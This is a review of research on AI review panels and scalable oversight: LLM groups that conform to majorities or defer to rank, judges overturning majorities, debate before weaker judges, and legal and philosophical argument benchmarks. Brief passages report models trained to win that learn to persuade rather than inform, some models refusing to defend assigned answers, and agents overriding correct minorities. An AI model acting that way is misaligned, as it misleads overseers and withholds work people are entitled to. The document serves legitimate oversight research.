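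Models that reason before answering withheld less, but they did not fall below the critical rate even when told to be honest, because they readily adopted the majority's answer. With reasoning switched off, the same models adopted the majority's answer less often, and discussion corrected more mistakes. The reasoning models also tended to share the clues that supported their own answers. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, shared more of the decisive clues and gained more from discussion.

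A follow-up with four models directly controlled whether team members withheld dissent. When members always had to state the majority's answer, the gain from discussion almost vanished. When they could never withhold dissent, only GPT-4o-mini's teams improved. The other three models already gave the same answers in public as in private.

The pattern also appeared in two of three other tests. It was unclear in the third, which required combining facts from several paragraphs. In that test, discussion moved more members away from the right answer than towards it, so γ was negative and no amount of openness could have helped.

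These findings support having reviewers write their first opinions separately, before there is a majority to fit in with. They are less informative about what happens when reviewers argue, because the members exchanged only a recommendation and at most one clue per round. A dissent with good reasons might persuade more members than a bare vote, but so might a clever bad argument.

### Correct minorities in larger groups

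Adding members to a discussion also gives a lone dissenter more colleagues to persuade. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared groups of three, five and seven models, which usually discussed a question for up to five rounds. The table shows how often a minority that was right at the start changed the final answer. The last column is calculated from the other two.

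| Group size | Correct minority prevailed (% of discussions) | Correct minority lost (% of discussions) | Share of correct minorities that prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.9 | 11.4 | 41% |
| 5 | 4.1 | 14.7 | 22% |
| 7 | 2.5 | 17.7 | 12% |

The larger groups were not significantly more accurate. They made fewer reasoning mistakes, but they also overrode more minorities that were correct and failed to recover when a member gave no answer, which offset the gain.

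Correct minorities did especially badly on yes-or-no ethical questions, where they prevailed in 2 percent of discussions and lost in 29 percent. Groups also abandoned a correct majority answer in 12 percent of the ethical discussions, compared with 4 percent overall. These questions are the closest in the study to philosophy, though moral philosophers mostly argue about questions with no accepted answer.

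Pitre and colleagues also compared discussions that ended in right and wrong answers. Reasoning mistakes appeared in 35 percent of both. In 60 percent of the discussions that ended in a wrong answer, and 8 percent of those that ended in a right one, the group kept to a wrong view of the problem after somebody had corrected it. Members' confidence, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose by about 5 points when the final answer was right and by 10 when it was wrong.

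Giving the models better information helped far more than adding members. On questions that required facts from several texts, letting the models look up the texts cut the failure rate from 75 to 36 percent. Wisconsin's appeals have a similar advantage, since a new lawyer can add facts before the reviewing court rules. Most models in the study were small or medium-sized ones that anyone can download, so stronger models might handle disagreement better.

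Rank can also silence a minority. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, studied systems in which models play medical specialists and agree on a diagnosis. The researchers checked an automatic auditor against medical experts, then used it to examine 14,400 cases. In 29 percent of cases, the system relied on a member's assigned role when it should have checked the evidence. In 5 percent, a wrong consensus overrode a correct minority.

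The systems also relied more on rank as they reviewed their conclusions, from 35 percent at the first attempt to 69 percent at the third. This is a reason not to give one model on a philosophy review panel the title of senior reviewer.

### Deciding when to overturn a majority

If a minority is sometimes right, a panel could let somebody overturn the majority. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Minority Sentinel* with three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models answered 1,754 questions about science, mathematics, common sense and other subjects, first separately and then after two rounds of debate. They ended up split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of these, about a quarter.

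The majority vote was right 74.3 percent of the time. A perfect judge who sided with the minority on exactly those 175 questions would have raised this to 84.3 percent. He and colleagues compared two imperfect judges: GPT-4o, which read the whole debate, and a statistical classifier, which estimated from past examples how likely the minority was to be right.

| | Overturned rightly | Overturned wrongly | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
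|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70 | 94 | −1.4 |
| Classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.7 |
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 |

GPT-4o overturned the majority in favor of a correct minority more often than the classifier did, but it overturned so many decisions that it introduced more errors than it corrected. This fits the earlier arithmetic about courts, which supported reversing only in clear cases.

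The classifier mostly used signs of how the debate had gone, such as how many members had changed their answers, whether the minority kept to its position and brought new arguments, and how often members endorsed each side's reasoning. He and colleagues think it did better because it does not share the language models' blind spots. But eight of its 22 inputs came from GPT-4o, which rated the quality of each side's reasoning, among other things. Without those eight, the gain was 1.4 points.

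The gain of 1.7 points is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose a separate cut-off for each subject after seeing which worked best. With a single cut-off for all subjects, the gain was 1.1 points. The comparison may also understate how well language models can judge, since stronger models than GPT-4o now exist, and He and colleagues could have told GPT-4o to overturn only in clear cases.

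A more basic difficulty is that the classifier learned from hundreds of split votes with known answers, and nobody has such a collection for disputed philosophical questions. A classifier trained on other subjects might not work on philosophy, because the signs were much more useful in some subjects than in others. In mathematics, all 11 decisions to overturn were right, while in one test of common sense only three of five were.

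### Two advocates before a weaker judge

Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way to let people supervise AI systems on questions those people could not answer alone. Two models argue for opposite answers, rather than looking for the right answer together as models were supposed to in the experiments above, and a judge picks the winner. The judge can be a person or a weaker model, and may know much less than the debaters.

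For example, one model might write that a 400-page court record contains no evidence that the owner agreed to a wider oven door. The judge does not have time to read the whole record, but if the other model cites a letter on page 212, the judge has to check only that page. If the first model replies that the letter concerns a different oven, the judge can check that too. Each exchange narrows the dispute until it depends on a question the judge can decide.

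*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains the mathematical case for debate. Given enough rounds, a judge who can check only simple steps could in principle settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. This result assumes that the judge can decide the last step correctly. But a debate about philosophy may narrow down to a premise, such as what it means to have someone's values, that the judge is no better able to settle than the original question.

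Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), experiments published in 2023 and 2024 found that judges were less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. In the experiments with human judges, many mistakes happened because the consultant had obscured relevant evidence that an opponent could have pointed to.

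Newer results are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded judges' opinions before each debate to separate what they learned from what they already knew. Debates helped human judges correct their opinions. When the judges were weaker language models, the effect ranged from significant improvement to lower accuracy, and in most settings they showed no gain comparable to that of the human judges.

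By contrast, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit for weak model judges. In its version of debate, a stronger model proposes an answer, a critic comments on it, and the judge's verdict serves as a training signal. The paper also describes a 2025 comparison of four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate did best, but all four worked less often as the stronger system improved.

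*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists several ways debate fails. Models trained to win may learn to persuade rather than to inform. The judge may not know enough to follow the arguments. Some models refuse to defend an answer they consider wrong, and models argue better for positions they already hold. This last finding is another reason for the opponent to be a reviewer who already rejects the paper.

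The paper proposes that the two models work together to find the simplest point on which their disagreement depends, and let the judge decide it. It reports an advantage over debate, particularly when the judge is much weaker than the models. Lawyers do something similar when they agree before a trial on which facts are in dispute. For philosophy, a short list of disputed premises would be valuable even if the judge could not tell which were true.

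### Errors planted in court judgments

*AR-BENCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models almost the same job as a reviewing court. The researchers took real Chinese criminal judgments and planted errors in some of them by changing or omitting charges, imposing prison terms and fines outside the legal limits, or ignoring circumstances that should have affected the sentence. Fourteen models had to identify whether a judgment contained an error, what kind it was, and what the judgment should have been.

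The best model correctly determined whether a judgment contained an error 92 percent of the time. The best result for correcting errors was 74 percent. In a comparison on 150 judgments, people and the model Qwen3-Max were almost equally good at detecting errors, but people scored 70 on correction and the model scored 54. The scale runs from 0 to 100 and balances missed answers against false ones. Models trained specifically for law did worse than general ones.

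The models were good at replacing a wrong charge but struggled to add a missing one. A reviewer of philosophy may also struggle with an unstated assumption, because there is no sentence to object to.

Li and colleagues also varied what they gave Qwen3-Max to read. Given only the facts and the judgment, the model detected errors with 92 percent accuracy. Adding the court's reasoning raised this to 95 percent, even though the reasoning also contained the error. Then adding the text of the cited laws lowered it to 93 percent. Written reasons therefore seem to help a reviewer, but adding more material does not always help.

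These were mistakes in applying settled rules, such as a sentence of 12 years where the law allows at most 10. The results are encouraging for catching an invalid step in an argument or a misquoted source, but they don't show that a model can tell whether a disputed rule is right.

### Whether models would have dissented

In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), Zheng, Lee and colleagues studied how language models handle disputed rules. They chose 110 U.S. Supreme Court decisions, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. They gave ten recent models the facts and a yes-or-no legal question, but neither opinion. The models sided with the majority 91 percent of the time.

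This does not show that the majorities were right, because the decisions are public and the models may have remembered them. But someone who consulted these models would rarely have heard the dissenters' answer, even though Supreme Court justices had defended it in every case.

The researchers then described an unnamed justice's legal philosophy to the models and asked how that justice would answer. The description covered 14 questions, such as whether the justice leaned towards natural law or the view that law is what people have enacted. The models now predicted the dissenters' answers correctly 41 percent of the time, up from 9 percent, but their accuracy on the majority's answers fell from 91 to 83 percent.

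Posner and Saran suspected that a language model could not reproduce the variety of philosophies on a court. These results suggest that instructions can produce some of it. For example, a panel could assign each reviewer a different theory of what values are. But a reviewer arguing from an assigned theory is closer to a devil's advocate than a sincere dissenter. Assigning theories also may not remove mistakes the models share, such as getting the same fact wrong.

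### Tests on philosophical arguments

A few researchers have tested models directly on philosophical and moral arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) collects positions on philosophical and moral questions, along with critiques of them, and measures how closely models' ratings of the critiques match a person's. The dataset has 287 positions and 763 critiques, all written by people, according to *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which uses it to test other models.

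A human rater scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven qualities, including correctness, clarity, strength, and how central its target is to the position. For most critiques, half of a model's penalty depends on how far its overall score is from the rater's. Another fifth depends on strength multiplied by centrality. A critique that completely refutes a side remark might score 1.0 for strength and 0.1 for centrality, which gives 0.1. In the invented case, the objection that the paper had misdated a source would get a low score for this reason.

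Models that people generally consider better also did better on this test, but they made some obvious misjudgments. In one failure, a model praised a critique as excellent, extremely clear and "devastating". A panel with that weakness would uphold bad objections, which can do as much damage as missing good ones.

The human scores record how one careful reader judged each critique. Another philosopher might disagree, so the scores are not ground truth. A model that matched them perfectly would also reproduce any mistakes that reader made. The scores are most useful for faults that philosophers of different schools would recognize, such as a critique that attacks a claim the author never made.

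*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) tests whether models can defend their reasoning. A model considers a dilemma, then answers critical questions about its reasoning. Two other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, score the defence, and people check the cases where the two disagree. This uses people's time efficiently, but it misses cases where both models make the same mistake. Rao and Callison-Burch's graders made many such mistakes, so it would be safer to have people check a random sample of the agreements too.

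Developers could also train models to argue better. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) studied models trained on moral arguments that the models themselves had rewarded. The training made them more decisive but also easier to sway. A reviewer with both traits would give a firm verdict on a paper and might then abandon it when the author objected, even if the objection was weak.
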